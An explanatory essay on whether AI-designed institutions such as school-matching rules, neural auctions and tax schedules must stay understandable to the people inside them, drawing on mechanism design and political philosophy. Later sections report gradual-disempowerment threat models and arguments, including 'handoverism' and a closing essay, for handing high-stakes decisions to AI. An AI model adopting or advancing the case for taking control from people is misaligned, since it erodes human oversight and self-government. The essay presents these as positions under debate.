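# Should AI-Designed Institutions Be Required to Stay Legible to the People Inside Them?

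## What an AI-designed institution is, and what it means for one to be legible

An AI-designed institution is a set of rules for distributing goods, burdens or power that was found by a computer search rather than written by a committee or an economist. Such rules can set taxes, run auctions, count votes or assign children to schools. Economists call a set of rules like this a mechanism. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* describes mechanism design as the study of how to steer wealth, information or power among people with their own interests towards a chosen objective. AI can search through far more candidate rules than a person can, and some of the rules it finds are too complicated for the people subject to them to understand. People disagree about whether the law or anyone else should require these institutions to stay legible, meaning that the people inside them can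 understand them.

*The high school hunt* (Zimmer, 2026) reports that roughly 68,000 eighth graders applied to New York City high schools in the last round, choosing among 700 programs in 400 schools. Of these applicants, 58% got an offer from their first choice and 82% from one of their top three. Suppose an AI system proposes a new assignment rule that would raise the first-choice share to 63%, giving about 3,400 more children a place at the school they most want. But the rule is a large neural network, and no parent can explain how it works.

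The 63% figure is invented, but neural matching rules exist. Ravindranath, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning for Two-Sided Matching*, trained a network that balanced two standard goals of matching substantially better than mixtures of two classic procedures did. But as *Rules, Choice, and Chance* (2026) points out, a rule that performs better overall may help some students and hurt others. A parent whose child loses a place under the new rule will want to know why, and the citywide figure doesn't explain that.

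### Mechanisms and their goals

Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, formally defines a mechanism as the messages each participant may send and a function that turns every combination of messages into an outcome. The message could be a ranked list of schools in a school system or a bid in an auction. The designer chooses the function, and the operator, who may be someone else, runs it and could depart from it.

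Designers want several things from a mechanism and can seldom have them all. One is efficiency. An assignment of school places is efficient if no other assignment would leave some child better off and none worse off, and an auction is efficient if the item goes to whoever values it most. Sellers also care about revenue. Another goal is fairness, which has many formal definitions, some of which conflict with ordinary judgement. In *Explainability in Mechanism Design*, Alape Suryanarayana, Sarne and Kraus describe three housemates with a total rent of $3, each of whom values a different room at $3 and the other two at nothing. Suppose each takes the room they value and the first housemate pays the whole rent. This division counts as envy-free because nobody would prefer another housemate's room at the price that housemate pays, but the one paying all the rent may still want an explanation.

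Truthfulness matters because a designer can hardly pursue the other goals without knowing what people want. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) uses a sealed-bid sale to show why this is difficult to learn. Buyers overstate what the item is worth to them if the highest bidder wins at a price fixed in advance, and understate it if the winner pays their own bid. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so an honest bid is best.

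*Designing Simple Mechanisms* (Li, 2024) shows why with the example of a bidder who values an item at $40 and considers bidding $50. If the highest rival bid is $30, both bids win and the price is $30 either way. If the highest rival bid is $60, both lose. Bidding $50 instead of $40 changes the result only when the highest rival bid is between $40 and $50, and then the bidder wins but pays more than the item is worth to them.

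A mechanism is strategy-proof if reporting the truth is a participant's best choice, whatever others do. Let g(v, r) be the outcome when a participant reports v and everyone else reports r. Strategy-proofness requires that a participant whose true preferences are v likes g(v, r) at least as well as g(w, r), for every false report w and every r.

A clock auction reaches the same result by raising the price step by step while each bidder decides only whether to stay or quit. The last one left wins at the current price. The bidder who values the item at $40 loses nothing by staying at $30 and can gain nothing by staying at $41. This bidder never has to think case by case about what rivals might have bid, a difference that Li formalized as "obvious strategy-proofness".

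### Assigning places without prices

Public schools cannot ration places by price, so they rely on students' ranked lists and on priorities, which may reflect siblings, distance or grades. *Allocating Students to Schools* (Che, Grenet and He, 2025) uses an example with three students, here called Ruth, Omar and Jane, and three schools with one seat each, here called Ash, Birch and Cedar. Ruth ranks Birch first, then Ash, then Cedar. Omar and Jane rank Ash first, then Birch, then Cedar. Ash gives priority to Ruth, then Jane, then Omar. Birch gives priority to Omar, then Ruth, then Jane.

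Boston once used a procedure called immediate acceptance, in which schools permanently fill their seats with students who ranked them first before considering students who ranked them second. Ruth gets Birch, Jane beats Omar for Ash, and Omar ends up at Cedar because Birch is already full. If Omar had falsely listed Birch first, Omar's priority there would have won the seat. The procedure is therefore not strategy-proof, and in a laboratory experiment that Che and colleagues cite, about 80% of subjects misreported their preferences under it.

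The other three procedures are all strategy-proof for the students:

- In serial dictatorship, students choose one after another in a fixed or random order. If the order is Jane, Omar, Ruth, then Jane takes Ash, Omar takes Birch and Ruth is left with Cedar. School priorities play no part.
- In deferred acceptance, students propose down their lists and schools hold the best proposals so far until no one is left to propose. Ash holds Jane and rejects Omar. Omar proposes to Birch and displaces Ruth, who proposes to Ash and displaces Jane. Birch rejects Jane too, so Jane goes to Cedar.
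- In top trading cycles, students trade priorities around closed loops. Draw an arrow from each student to their favourite school and from each school to its highest-priority student. Ruth leads to Birch, Birch to Omar, Omar to Ash and Ash back to Ruth. Ruth and Omar take the schools they want, and Jane gets what remains.

| Procedure | Ruth | Omar | Jane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate acceptance, honest lists | Birch (1st choice) | Cedar (3rd) | Ash (1st) |
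| Serial dictatorship, order Jane, Omar, Ruth | Cedar (3rd) | Birch (2nd) | Ash (1st) |
| Deferred acceptance | Ash (2nd) | Birch (2nd) | Cedar (3rd) |
| Top trading cycles | Birch (1st) | Ash (1st) | Cedar (3rd) |

Ruth and Omar would both be happier if they swapped the seats that deferred acceptance gives them. Top trading cycles makes the swap, but it also seats Omar at Ash ahead of Jane, who has better priority there and a fair complaint. Economists call that complaint justified envy. An assignment is stable if it wastes no seats, forces no one into an unwanted school and creates no justified envy. No procedure can guarantee both stability and efficiency.

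Most school systems have settled on deferred acceptance. New Orleans tried top trading cycles for a year and then switched. Che and colleagues say districts avoid top trading cycles because parents may not tolerate violations of their priorities and because school systems find the procedure hard to explain to them. Legibility therefore influenced the choice of institutions before neural networks were used to design them, and in this case it may have kept some children out of a school they preferred.

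### Three roles for AI

AI can stand in different relations to a rule, and how much anyone can read depends heavily on which it is.

In one arrangement, an AI designs a rule that people then run. In *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2025) have a language model write one function of an auction, the code that decides who wins. A simulation estimates the revenue from each version, and the model writes new versions based on the better ones. Hand-written code repairs any version in which a winner could lose by raising their bid, because such an auction would not be strategy-proof. The result is a program that a person can read and an operator could run without the language model. This arrangement can produce a short rule but doesn't guarantee one. Liu and colleagues note that older automated methods, which date from 2002,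 could produce "a giant inscrutable table of numbers".

In another arrangement, the AI is itself the rule, with a neural network taking in bids or rankings and producing allocations and payments. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) study such a network in *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms*. Researchers measure how truthful it is by estimating its "regret", the most that bidders could gain on average by misreporting. Nobody can read the rule off the network's parameters, though researchers can describe its behaviour after the fact. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* does this for a learned policy that shared out a common resource among human players. It reports, among other things, that the policy tended to divide the resource more equally when it was abundant. This is useful to know, but it isn't enough for a player to check a particular allocation.

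*Learning Neural Strategy-Proof Matching Mechanism from Examples* (Maruo, Takeuchi and Kashima, 2024) describes a hybrid that uses a neural network to set the order in which people choose, then runs ordinary serial dictatorship. The network computes the order only from public attributes, not from anyone's ranking, so ranking honestly remains the best strategy as long as people cannot alter those attributes. A participant could know that they should rank honestly without knowing why the network placed them ninetieth in line.

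An AI may also keep revising the rule. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a planner that could reward or penalise players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other. The planner rewarded cooperation at first, then switched to punishing betrayal as cooperation spread and the rewards grew costly. *The AI Economist*, a study of tax policy in a simulated economy, had the planner and the taxpayers learn at the same time, so each kept changing the problem the other faced. Both planners adapted in experiments, and Tacchetti and colleagues judged in 2025 that the field was still largely at the proof-of-concept stage. If a government let such a system go on learning after launch, any description of the rule would need to state the date it applied to.

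### Legible in what respect, and to whom

Understanding a rule can mean knowing at least four different things: what to do, whether one's own result is right, how the rule works, and what it is for and who chose it. An institution can make one of these clear but not the others.

You can know what to do under a rule without fully knowing how it works. *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas, 2022) separates the two. The usual description of deferred acceptance lists the steps that produce everyone's assignment, but proving that honest ranking is best takes a technical argument. The paper's alternative describes the process for one applicant at a time. The other applicants' lists and the priorities determine a menu of schools open to you, and you get the school on that menu that you ranked highest. Since your own list cannot change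 the menu, you have no reason to misreport your preferences. But this description leaves out how everyone else is assigned. The paper proves that no slight variation on the usual description of deferred acceptance can both explain everyone's assignment and make it clear that honest ranking is best, whereas for top trading cycles one can.

Knowing how to act in an institution is different from being able to check its results. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission used a clock auction with falling prices to buy broadcast rights from television stations. A station only had to leave the auction when the offer fell below what staying on the air was worth to it. But the algorithms behind the offers had to satisfy up to 2.7 million interference constraints, and Li notes that most bidders lacked the computing power to check whether those algorithms were running as intended. School applicants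 can check their results more easily if the district publishes cutoffs, the lowest score or priority that won a place at each school. A family can compare its child's score or priority with the cutoff without knowing anything about the algorithm.

Purpose is probably the easiest of the four to disclose when a rule has a stated objective. It becomes harder when a network learns from past decisions. Maruo and colleagues train theirs on example matchings because the people who made them may be unable to express their aims as a formula. An official could then name the office that adopted the rule but struggle to say what the rule is for.

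How legible an institution must be also depends on who has to understand it. The most demanding standard is that every participant can, including a parent who uses the system once and has one evening to learn it. A participant's adviser, such as a school counsellor, can handle a more complex system, and software may now fill that role. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) found that agents built on language models, unprompted, mentioned matching mechanisms by name in their reasoning, along with the best strategies for them. Participants who rely on an adviser don't need to understand the system themselves, but they do need to trust the adviser.

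An expert auditor can work with material that both would find too difficult. Kong and colleagues write for such auditors. They break a neural auction's internal activity into 512 candidate features, then scale individual features up and down to see whether revenue, bidders' gains or other results change as predicted. A court needs a rule definite enough to check a decision against. Che and colleagues mention that families have reason to sue when a school admits a student over another with higher priority. A judge can decide such a case only if the priorities are on record.

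*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "legibility" in a related sense, to mean that an AI agent's decisions should make sense to deployers, operators, users and affected outsiders. It uses "auditability" for whether someone can reconstruct what an agent did. The political scientist James Scott had earlier used "legible" to describe a society that officials make readable to the state, whereas the dispute over AI-designed institutions is about whether people can read the institution.

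### Three positions

One position holds that people should be subject only to rules they can understand. A second holds that institutions should be judged by their results, so a rule nobody can understand is acceptable if people fare better under it. A third position would allow computation of any complexity, provided that participants face simple choices and can check the outcome.

Some of the disagreement is about how much AI design improves on the best human design, and how much a school district or a treasury gives up by insisting on simple rules. Some is about whether people act well under rules they do not understand, whether they can audit and contest a result they cannot recompute, and whether their acceptance of it depends on understanding. The remaining dispute is legal, over whether a legislature could write a legibility requirement precise enough for a court to enforce.

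## The case for requiring that participants can understand the rules

Supporters of a legibility requirement argue that people have no duty to obey rules they cannot know, and that people need to understand rules to plan and to object. They also argue that citizens who cannot understand their institutions do not govern themselves and may fail to notice when an institution stops serving them. None of these arguments depends on whether people feel comfortable under rules they cannot understand, which is a question for surveys and experiments.

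The arguments differ on who has to understand, and on whether that person must understand the rule itself or only its aim and each participant's result.

### Rules that people can know

Fuller's *The Morality of Law* (1964) tells of a king named Rex who tries to make law and fails in eight ways, including by keeping the rules secret and later publishing rules that nobody can understand. Fuller concludes that a system which fails completely in any of the eight ways is not a legal system at all. According to the course notes in Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Spring 2022* (2022), Fuller's chief argument is that nobody can have a moral duty to obey a rule that is secret or unintelligible.

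Law works by guiding people's own choices, and a rule can guide only those who can find out what it requires. Someone who doesn't know a rule may still happen to follow it, but Bailey, in *The Promulgation of Law*, calls this coincidence rather than obedience.

This gives people a claim to know what to do, but not to know how an institution reaches its results. A school district with a strategy-proof network could meet that claim by telling parents to list schools honestly. The claim would be harder to meet if a network computed each household's tax from hundreds of facts, because a family could pay the bill when it arrived but couldn't work out beforehand whether a second job was worth taking.

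Fuller thought it would be foolish to try to teach every citizen the full meaning of every law. He still considered publication worthwhile even if only one person in a hundred read the rules for their own trade, because other people copy those who know the rules. Publication also lets the public criticise the rules and makes it harder for officials to disregard them.

Fuller might not have applied these demands to allocation. He argues in the same book that agencies could not award airline routes and television channels well through legal procedures, because they had to keep adjusting to circumstances instead of applying principles declared in advance. A defender can reply that a matching network fixed before anyone applies is a rule declared in advance. Fuller's argument better fits a system that keeps learning after launch, but such a system would conflict with another of his eight demands,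 that rules stay reasonably constant.

John Rawls asked for more than Fuller did. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), an institution's rules are public when everyone taking part knows what they would know if they had agreed to those rules, and knows that the others know it too. People can then tell what to expect of one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this idea of "public rules" from Rawls's idea of "public reason". Rawls admitted that real institutions do not always meet this condition and called it a simplifying assumption. He was firmer about principles of justice, which he said a society must be able to acknowledge openly. Hooker (2010), in *Publicity in Morality*, defends a similar condition on moral rules in general and notes that Rawls traced it back to Kant.

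The duty of public reason falls mainly on officials. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), Rawls asks judges, legislators and candidates for office to justify their decisions on constitutional essentials and basic justice with reasons they sincerely think other citizens could reasonably accept. The premise is that people who reason freely will disagree about fundamental values, so a justification for political power cannot rest on one group's values (*Public Justification*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

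The duty of public justification covers voting rules and the main features of a tax system. It doesn't cover an online advertising auction, and a school assignment rule is arguable. Even where the duty applies, it only requires officials to give reasons, which they could perhaps do without anyone understanding how the rule works. A school board might say that its network seats more children at schools they want and never overrides a sibling's priority, and any parent can weigh those reasons. The best reply is that such a statement leaves out much of what people disagree about. Seating one child ahead of another because of some mix of distance, grades and family income reflects a disputed view of what is fair, and parents who know only the network's aim can't tell which view it is. If that is right, public justification requires officials to disclose the factors a rule uses and roughly how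 it weighs them, but not the exact calculations.

### Planning a life and contesting a decision

In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, a statistical model for identifying poor teachers. The city fired teachers partly on the strength of its scores, and they could find nobody to explain why. Sarah Bax, a math teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it couldn't explain. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, uses the case to argue that people have a right to an explanation because they need one for "informed self-advocacy", which consists of three abilities:

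- Representation is the ability to put one's interests to the people who make the rules, for instance by commenting on a proposed regulation.
- Agency is the ability to plan around the rules, such as by earning the qualifications that a job requires.
- Accountability is the ability to get mistakes and unfair decisions corrected.

Vredenburgh uses the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's idea that a right limits what decision-makers may do. Justifying a right requires showing that it protects a weighty and widespread interest from a real threat, that alternatives would protect the interest less well, and that the burdens are tolerable for everyone. Vredenburgh argues that the interest in informed self-advocacy is weighty enough in institutions where some people have authority over others who cannot realistically leave. Punishment is the clearest example, since people commonly think it is legitimate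 only if those punished had a chance to avoid it by following the rules.

One objection is that people don't need explanations because they can protect themselves with evidence of unfair treatment. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013, and employers rejected him every time. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest score, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh argues that most people with the same evidence would not have known what to make of it, and would have needed to hear why the employer thought the test was relevant to the job.

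The explanation doesn't have to be detailed. Australia's government used an algorithm to look for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's yearly income evenly across the year. Suppose a fruit picker earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half. The algorithm would record $1,000 in every fortnight, and any benefits the picker drew while out of work could look like overpayments. Vredenburgh says that once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct mistaken debt notices without learning exactly how the system had produced theirs.

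Vredenburgh asks institutions to explain their main rules and the reasons for them. Where people need to plan, institutions should also explain what tends to bring about the result those people want. Vredenburgh also wants institutions to provide free experts to help people understand these explanations, much as welfare offices assign caseworkers. When Indiana tried automating its welfare decisions, a state senator complained that people who received a notice saying "failure to cooperate" no longer had anyone to call. Vredenburgh would even let a complex algorithm keep making decisions while institutions use a simpler model to explain them.

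That concession creates a problem, because a simple model that matches a network's decisions in 95% of cases gives a false explanation to the other 5% of people, who may have the best reason to complain. Vredenburgh acknowledges that misleading explanations could help conceal unfair decisions. Taylor (2023) argues in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation* that the explanations people want may be impossible to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes instead.

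Vredenburgh would vary the requirement with the stakes. Where an institution allocates serious harms or entitlements, the right rules out any opaque procedure that gives people no opportunity to learn how to conform. Where it allocates benefits, more abstract explanations can be enough, as long as everyone is equally well placed to use them. Under this test, a government could not impose tax penalties through a network whose requirements nobody could discover. It might be able to use an opaque network to assign places at selective schools, but not if families who could afford consultants understood it better than everyone else.

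Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that decision-makers owe explanations first to the political community and only secondarily to the person a decision affects. In Lazar's view, power over other people is presumptively in tension with their freedom, with equality between citizens and with collective self-determination. Those who govern can answer that objection only if they use their power by proper procedures and have the right to hold it. They must also give explanations that let citizens find out whether both conditions are met.

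Lazar illustrates the last step with a town that lets a computer choose 100 litter constables at random and keeps no record of the choice. One of them orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop. If the constable had authority, you would have some reason to obey. But nobody can check who was chosen, so Lazar concludes that the town has not given the constables any authority.

Because the duty is owed to the whole community, a fair result for one person does not fulfil it. A student assigned to exactly the right school by a network that no elected body had authorised might have no personal complaint, but other citizens still would. The system must be understandable to a "reasonably competent" citizen, who need not follow every detail. Officials must be able to show which rules and data it used, whether it treated similar people alike, whether a trivial change in the data would have reversed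 its decision, and who authorised it. Lazar says explicitly that the duty does not require detailed technical accounts of how complex models work.

Some of that is beyond most competent citizens. A parent can read a page of priorities but can't test whether a network treats similar applicants alike. Lazar suggests running comparisons that hold the relevant facts about two people constant and vary one that should not matter, such as race. Lazar concedes that these tests are limited because a model can infer race from other facts. The results would be easy to read, but a parent would have to trust whoever ran the tests.

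Another objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation. Most people would choose a medical treatment that works better over one that doctors can explain. Lazar replies that medicine is special because trials can verify that a treatment works, patients have reason to trust their doctors, and doctors want what patients want. School assignment can also be verified fairly well, since a district can measure how many children get a school they asked for. But families compete for seats, so no network can serve all their interests at once.

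### Governing ourselves

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), Danaher asks what happens to self-government when algorithms shape how far people can take part in public decisions and understand them. Danaher calls a system where this happens an "algocracy", even if people still sign off on every decision.

Danaher adapts an argument by the philosopher David Estlund. If good outcomes are what make a government legitimate, and some people are better than others at producing good outcomes, then it seems that those people should rule. Estlund calls this the threat of "epistocracy", or rule by those who know best. Estlund rejects such rule because a government must be able to justify itself to people in terms they can understand. Danaher replaces the wise rulers with algorithms:

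1. Legitimate public decision-making must let people take part in it and comprehend it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for either.
3. Growing reliance on algorithms is therefore a threat to legitimacy.

Danaher thinks people need to understand more than a system's aim. Amazon stocks some warehouses by an algorithm that puts each item wherever there is shelf space. Workers understand that this saves room, but they can't find anything without a route from the algorithm. Danaher worries that public institutions will develop in the same way. If a government uses an algorithm to pick out likely tax evaders, citizens should be able to examine and criticise the factors it relies on, because coercing them without that chance fails to respect them as equals. They don't need to understand the algorithm in extremely fine detail.

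Danaher is stricter than Vredenburgh or Lazar about who has to understand the rules. He argues that expert review would only replace rule by algorithms with rule by the experts who can understand them. He grants that citizens already depend on experts, but calls this a compromise worth escaping if possible. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court set a similarly strict standard for voting machines in 2009, but it would be hard to hold a tax code to that standard.

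In 2016, Danaher gave several reasons to doubt that the standard could be met by giving every citizen an AI assistant to explain the algorithms that govern them. Companies and governments hold the data that individuals would need. Citizens would depend on whoever built the assistant. And a person who relies on one may defer to it without understanding, as people do with a calculator. Ordinary people now have far more capable assistants, but these worries remain. A parent whose assistant says that a network is fair has a second opinion, which may be valuable, but still can't explain why it is fair.

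Danaher also does not argue for a ban. Algorithms may collect taxes better than understaffed agencies, and careful design may make them less biased than officials. Danaher therefore treats lost comprehension as a drawback that a society might accept for sufficient gains. To justify a requirement from this argument, a supporter has to show that the drawback usually outweighs the gains.

Lazar gives one reason to value understanding the rules. Someone who makes every decision by horoscope might, by luck, do very well. Lazar judges this person less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. A community that follows a rule nobody can explain is in a similar position, even if the rule works.

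The comparison can be challenged, because a community could have good evidence that a network works, which the follower of horoscopes lacks. The community could also adopt the network by vote and keep the power to repeal it. Self-government would then depend on who chooses the rule, which is closer to Teslo's concern in *Handing over humanity* (2026). Some people building AI in San Francisco think that humanity will, or should, hand control of its future to a benevolent AI. The essay quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's suggestion that people who were satisfied that a godlike AI was fully aligned might ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that such a system is benevolent, what democracy would mean under it, and when most of humanity would get to consent.

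These are objections to losing control, which can happen with or without loss of understanding. If an AI imposed a one-page tax schedule that nobody could repeal, everyone might understand it and the public would still not govern itself. An opaque schedule that voters had adopted and could repeal would leave them in charge, at least formally. A supporter of legibility can answer that repeal is a crude form of control. Voters who understand a tax schedule can ask their representatives to keep the credit for children and lower the top rate, while voters who don't can only keep or replace the whole schedule. For this purpose it may be enough that legislators and rival parties understand the rule itself, and not just its aim.

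### Noticing when an institution goes wrong

Institutions sometimes stop serving the people they were built for, and someone has to notice. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how AI could make this both more likely and harder to correct, without any AI system seizing power or disobeying its instructions:

1. Economies, states and cultures currently serve human interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
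2. People keep them in line deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because these systems need human work and thought. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes, for example, has a reason to educate them.
3. As AI takes over that work, both kinds of influence weaken. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue and can afford to pay less attention to their citizens.
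4. These systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. Companies that grow rich by replacing workers can use the money to influence the laws on replacing workers.
6. People end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps permanently, and in the worst case unable to secure what they need to survive.

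Legibility matters most for people's deliberate control of institutions. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if AI systems draft and interpret laws, citizens could be subject to rules they can't understand or navigate without AI help. Officials might need more AI to review those systems. They propose requiring AI systems or their outputs to meet "high levels of human understandability", so that people can still navigate law, institutions and science on their own. They also suggest tracking the complexity of legislation as a rough measure of how much people can follow.

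Good statistics may not reveal the same problems, because they can improve while an institution gets worse. Immediate acceptance, Boston's old school assignment procedure, encourages families to list a school they can get into as their first choice instead of the one they want. The share of children who receive their "first choice" then rises, although the children are no better off. Anyone who understands the procedure can see why the figure is misleading, but if a neural network created the same incentive, officials might treat the figure as a success for years.

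A few researchers or journalists could warn the public about a bad rule, so correcting it doesn't require every parent to understand it. They would need to be independent of the operator and able to see the rule as well as each child's result, because a network can apply its rule correctly to every child while the rule itself serves the wrong goal. Outcome data could reveal some failures without anyone reading the rule, as when patients on a poorly understood drug get sicker. That works best for harms that someone has thought to measure.

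A more serious difficulty is that understanding doesn't give people power. Citizens of an oil state may know how their government spends its oil money and still be unable to change it. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that human influence comes largely from being needed, a legibility requirement would leave much of the problem unsolved. Its defenders can say only that people who see what is happening have a better chance of acting while they still have leverage. They also have to assume that the danger is real. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a related one, points out that such accounts combine uninterrupted progress in AI with a gradual loss of human power.

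The danger, if it is real, comes from many institutions adopting opaque rules. One opaque school assignment rule will not disempower anybody, and a district that weighs its benefits against its drawbacks may reasonably adopt it. But a tax office, a court and a housing authority could each do the same, until citizens understood very little of how the state treated them. None of these bodies has much reason to consider the combined effect, so this argument supports a general requirement more strongly than case-by-case review.

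## The case for judging institutions by their results

Suppose a hospital network can give out donated kidneys using either a waiting list that everyone understands or a program that nobody can follow but that saves 50 more lives a year. Patients under the program may resent not knowing why someone else went first. But if the network uses the waiting list, 50 more people die each year, and it would be hard to tell their families that the other patients preferred a rule they could understand.

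The numbers are invented, but the argument applies wherever a simpler rule produces worse results. Requiring rules to be legible also harms people, and they are easy to overlook because nobody knows who they are.

### Institutions as tools

In *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004), the philosopher Richard Arneson defends instrumentalism, the general view behind this argument. Instrumentalists regard political institutions as tools and think people should have whichever ones produce the best results over time. Arneson applies this even to democracy. A vote gives each citizen a little power over everyone else, and he argues that nobody has a right to power over others unless the arrangement serves those others well. When democracy is justified, he thinks, it is because it tends to protect people's rights better than the alternatives.

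Someone who thinks this about voting will probably think it about understanding, too. Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on the interests that explanations protect, such as being able to plan and correct mistakes. An instrumentalist can agree that those interests matter and still ask how much of something else, such as years of life or places at good schools, people should give up for them.

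In the New York school example, the imagined neural network gave about 3,400 more children their first choice, but that is a net figure. Perhaps 5,000 children gain a first-choice place and 1,600 lose one. Those 1,600 would have a complaint if the city adopted the network, and they couldn't find out why they lost. The 5,000 would also have a complaint if the city kept the old rule, although none of them would know it. An instrumentalist counts both groups, and might still reject the network if the 1,600 were mostly poor children who already had the worst schools. Arneson judges institutions by how well they secure justice, which includes how they share out benefits.

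Instrumentalists also have to count the harm that opacity does. If parents misreport their preferences because they don't trust the network, or officials use its complexity to hide favours, the results get worse. An instrumentalist may therefore choose legible rules quite often, and could even support a general requirement if officials judged individual cases badly enough. But an instrumentalist can't insist on legibility regardless of its effect on results. The strength of the case then depends on how much better AI-designed rules are, which has to be measured.

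### The parity argument

People already live under rules they don't understand. Few taxpayers could explain the tax code, and few borrowers could say how a central bank's interest rate affects the price of bread. Most people accept this if the results are tolerable. According to the parity argument, it is a double standard to demand more legibility from an institution because an AI designed it.

Markets may be the best example. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek imagines that tin has become scarcer, either because someone found a new use for it or because a source of supply disappeared. The price rises, and people who use tin start to economise on it without needing to know which happened. Each responds to one number, and together they adjust to facts that no single person knows. Hayek thought people would have celebrated the price system as a triumph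 of the human mind if somebody had designed it.

The example of prices supports the parity argument up to a point. A price gives buyers the information they need to act, even if the process behind it is obscure. Parents could likewise use a strategy-proof school assignment network knowing only that they should rank schools honestly. But no one controls the market price of tin, so no official can quietly adjust it for a friend. A buyer who dislikes one seller's price can also try another seller, while a family has only one school district and one tax authority.

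Hayek also doubted that a central planner could gather the knowledge that prices convey. An AI that assigned goods by predicting what people wanted would face this objection in full, but an AI-designed auction partly avoids it because bids still show what people want. Hayek's arguments help defend an opaque market but offer little support for an opaque tax, because he held governments to a stricter standard than markets. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he argued that a government should be bound by rules announced in advance, so that people can foresee how it will use its power over them.

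Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi group AI with these older institutions in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026). They define a social technology as a systematic means of reorganising relationships among human beings, and count markets, bureaucracies and democracy as earlier examples. They are writing about large language models, which connect users with the people who wrote the training text while giving users the illusion of dealing only with a machine. They note that modern life is full of such relationships.

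If Farrell and Shalizi are right, it would be odd to treat opacity as a problem unique to AI. But their account also makes it harder for an official to offer "the algorithm decided" as a full explanation. They note that someone with the right access to a language model can trace its output back to particular texts and the people who wrote them. People also chose a neural matching rule's objective, gathered its training data and decided to use the rule.

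### What human-made rules leave behind

The usual reply to the parity argument is that a complicated human rule has authors, records and experts that people can consult. A taxpayer who can't follow the tax code can hire an accountant to find the clause that determined how much they owe. A court can read what legislators said about that clause, but nobody can do either of these things with the parameters of a neural network.

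This reply's point about authors is weaker than it looks. Hundreds of legislators may vote for a tax bill for different reasons and without reading it, and the people who wrote an old provision may be dead. A network's developers could keep a complete record of its objective, its data and every version they tried. Anyone with access could also run the network on a million invented families to see what it would do, which nobody can do with a legislature.

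Those tests produce a list of decisions, though, and a person contesting a decision needs to know whether the reason for it was good. The accountant's expertise is harder to replace for the same reason. An accountant can work out what a client owes from the tax code, and a second accountant can check the first. Kong and colleagues' work on neural auctions shows that researchers can recover some of how a network reaches its results, but nobody could yet use their 512 candidate features in a hearing to derive the correct price. AI auditors might take over some of this work.

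AI has recently made the difference between written rules and networks easier to see. *The downside of robot solutionism* (Farrell, 2026) discusses an *Economist* article which described AI as superb at reading small print and finding loopholes, and warned that British citizens were using it to file so many objections and appeals that they could overwhelm the state. An AI assistant can help someone appeal against a benefits decision partly because the rules are written down. If a network had made the decision, the assistant would have far less to work with.

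The reply is therefore much stronger against a network that is itself the rule than against a rule written as a short program. The auction rules that Liu and colleagues' language model writes are short programs that an expert can read as easily as any other code. They lack only a legislative debate, which the body adopting them could hold.

Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within 5 to 20 years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore" in finance, politics or science. Anyone making the parity argument would point out that most people already have little idea how finance works, but Harari's worry is that even the experts won't understand it. The parity argument is a good objection to requiring that every participant understand every rule, since almost no large institution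 meets that standard. It gives much less support to a rule that no one can understand, because there are few precedents for a government imposing one.

### Handing decisions to AI

Some writers go further and would let AI make decisions as well as design rules. Scott Alexander, the blogger whom Teslo quotes, published *Against Against Handover* in October 2026. It treats the state as a service provider whose work might be automated. Parekh's newsletter essay *AI* (2026) summarises Alexander's distinction between two views. "Successionism" holds that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth even at the expense of human interests. Alexander says almost everyone in AI safety opposes it. "Handoverism" holds that people should keep putting their own interests first, but that the best way to serve those interests may be to put aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably pursues the aims people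 intended, in positions of control. Alexander finds this view plausible.

This is instrumentalism applied to the whole of government. If people want safe streets, good schools and low taxes, and an AI can do better on all three, objecting to its role may look sentimental. But people also use the state to settle what they want when they disagree. A bus company can measure whether its buses arrive on time, but running them better doesn't resolve whether the city should spend its money on buses or nurseries.

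Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, addresses this problem more directly by arguing that AI could be better than people at choosing goals as well as pursuing them. The essay was a personal guest post in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation where the writer was a visiting scholar. It argues that people should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that reflect on moral arguments and change their minds. It claims that such systems could be more virtuous than people, far more intelligent, and fast enough to cope with very rapid technological change.

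The essay takes the loss of human control seriously. Bentham's Bulldog replies that:

- Voters already hand decisions to representatives, and few people object to barring children from voting.
- Nobody thinks people who know nothing about cancer need a say in which treatments researchers develop.
- Most future minds may be digital, so keeping power in human hands could disenfranchise many more beings than handing it over would.
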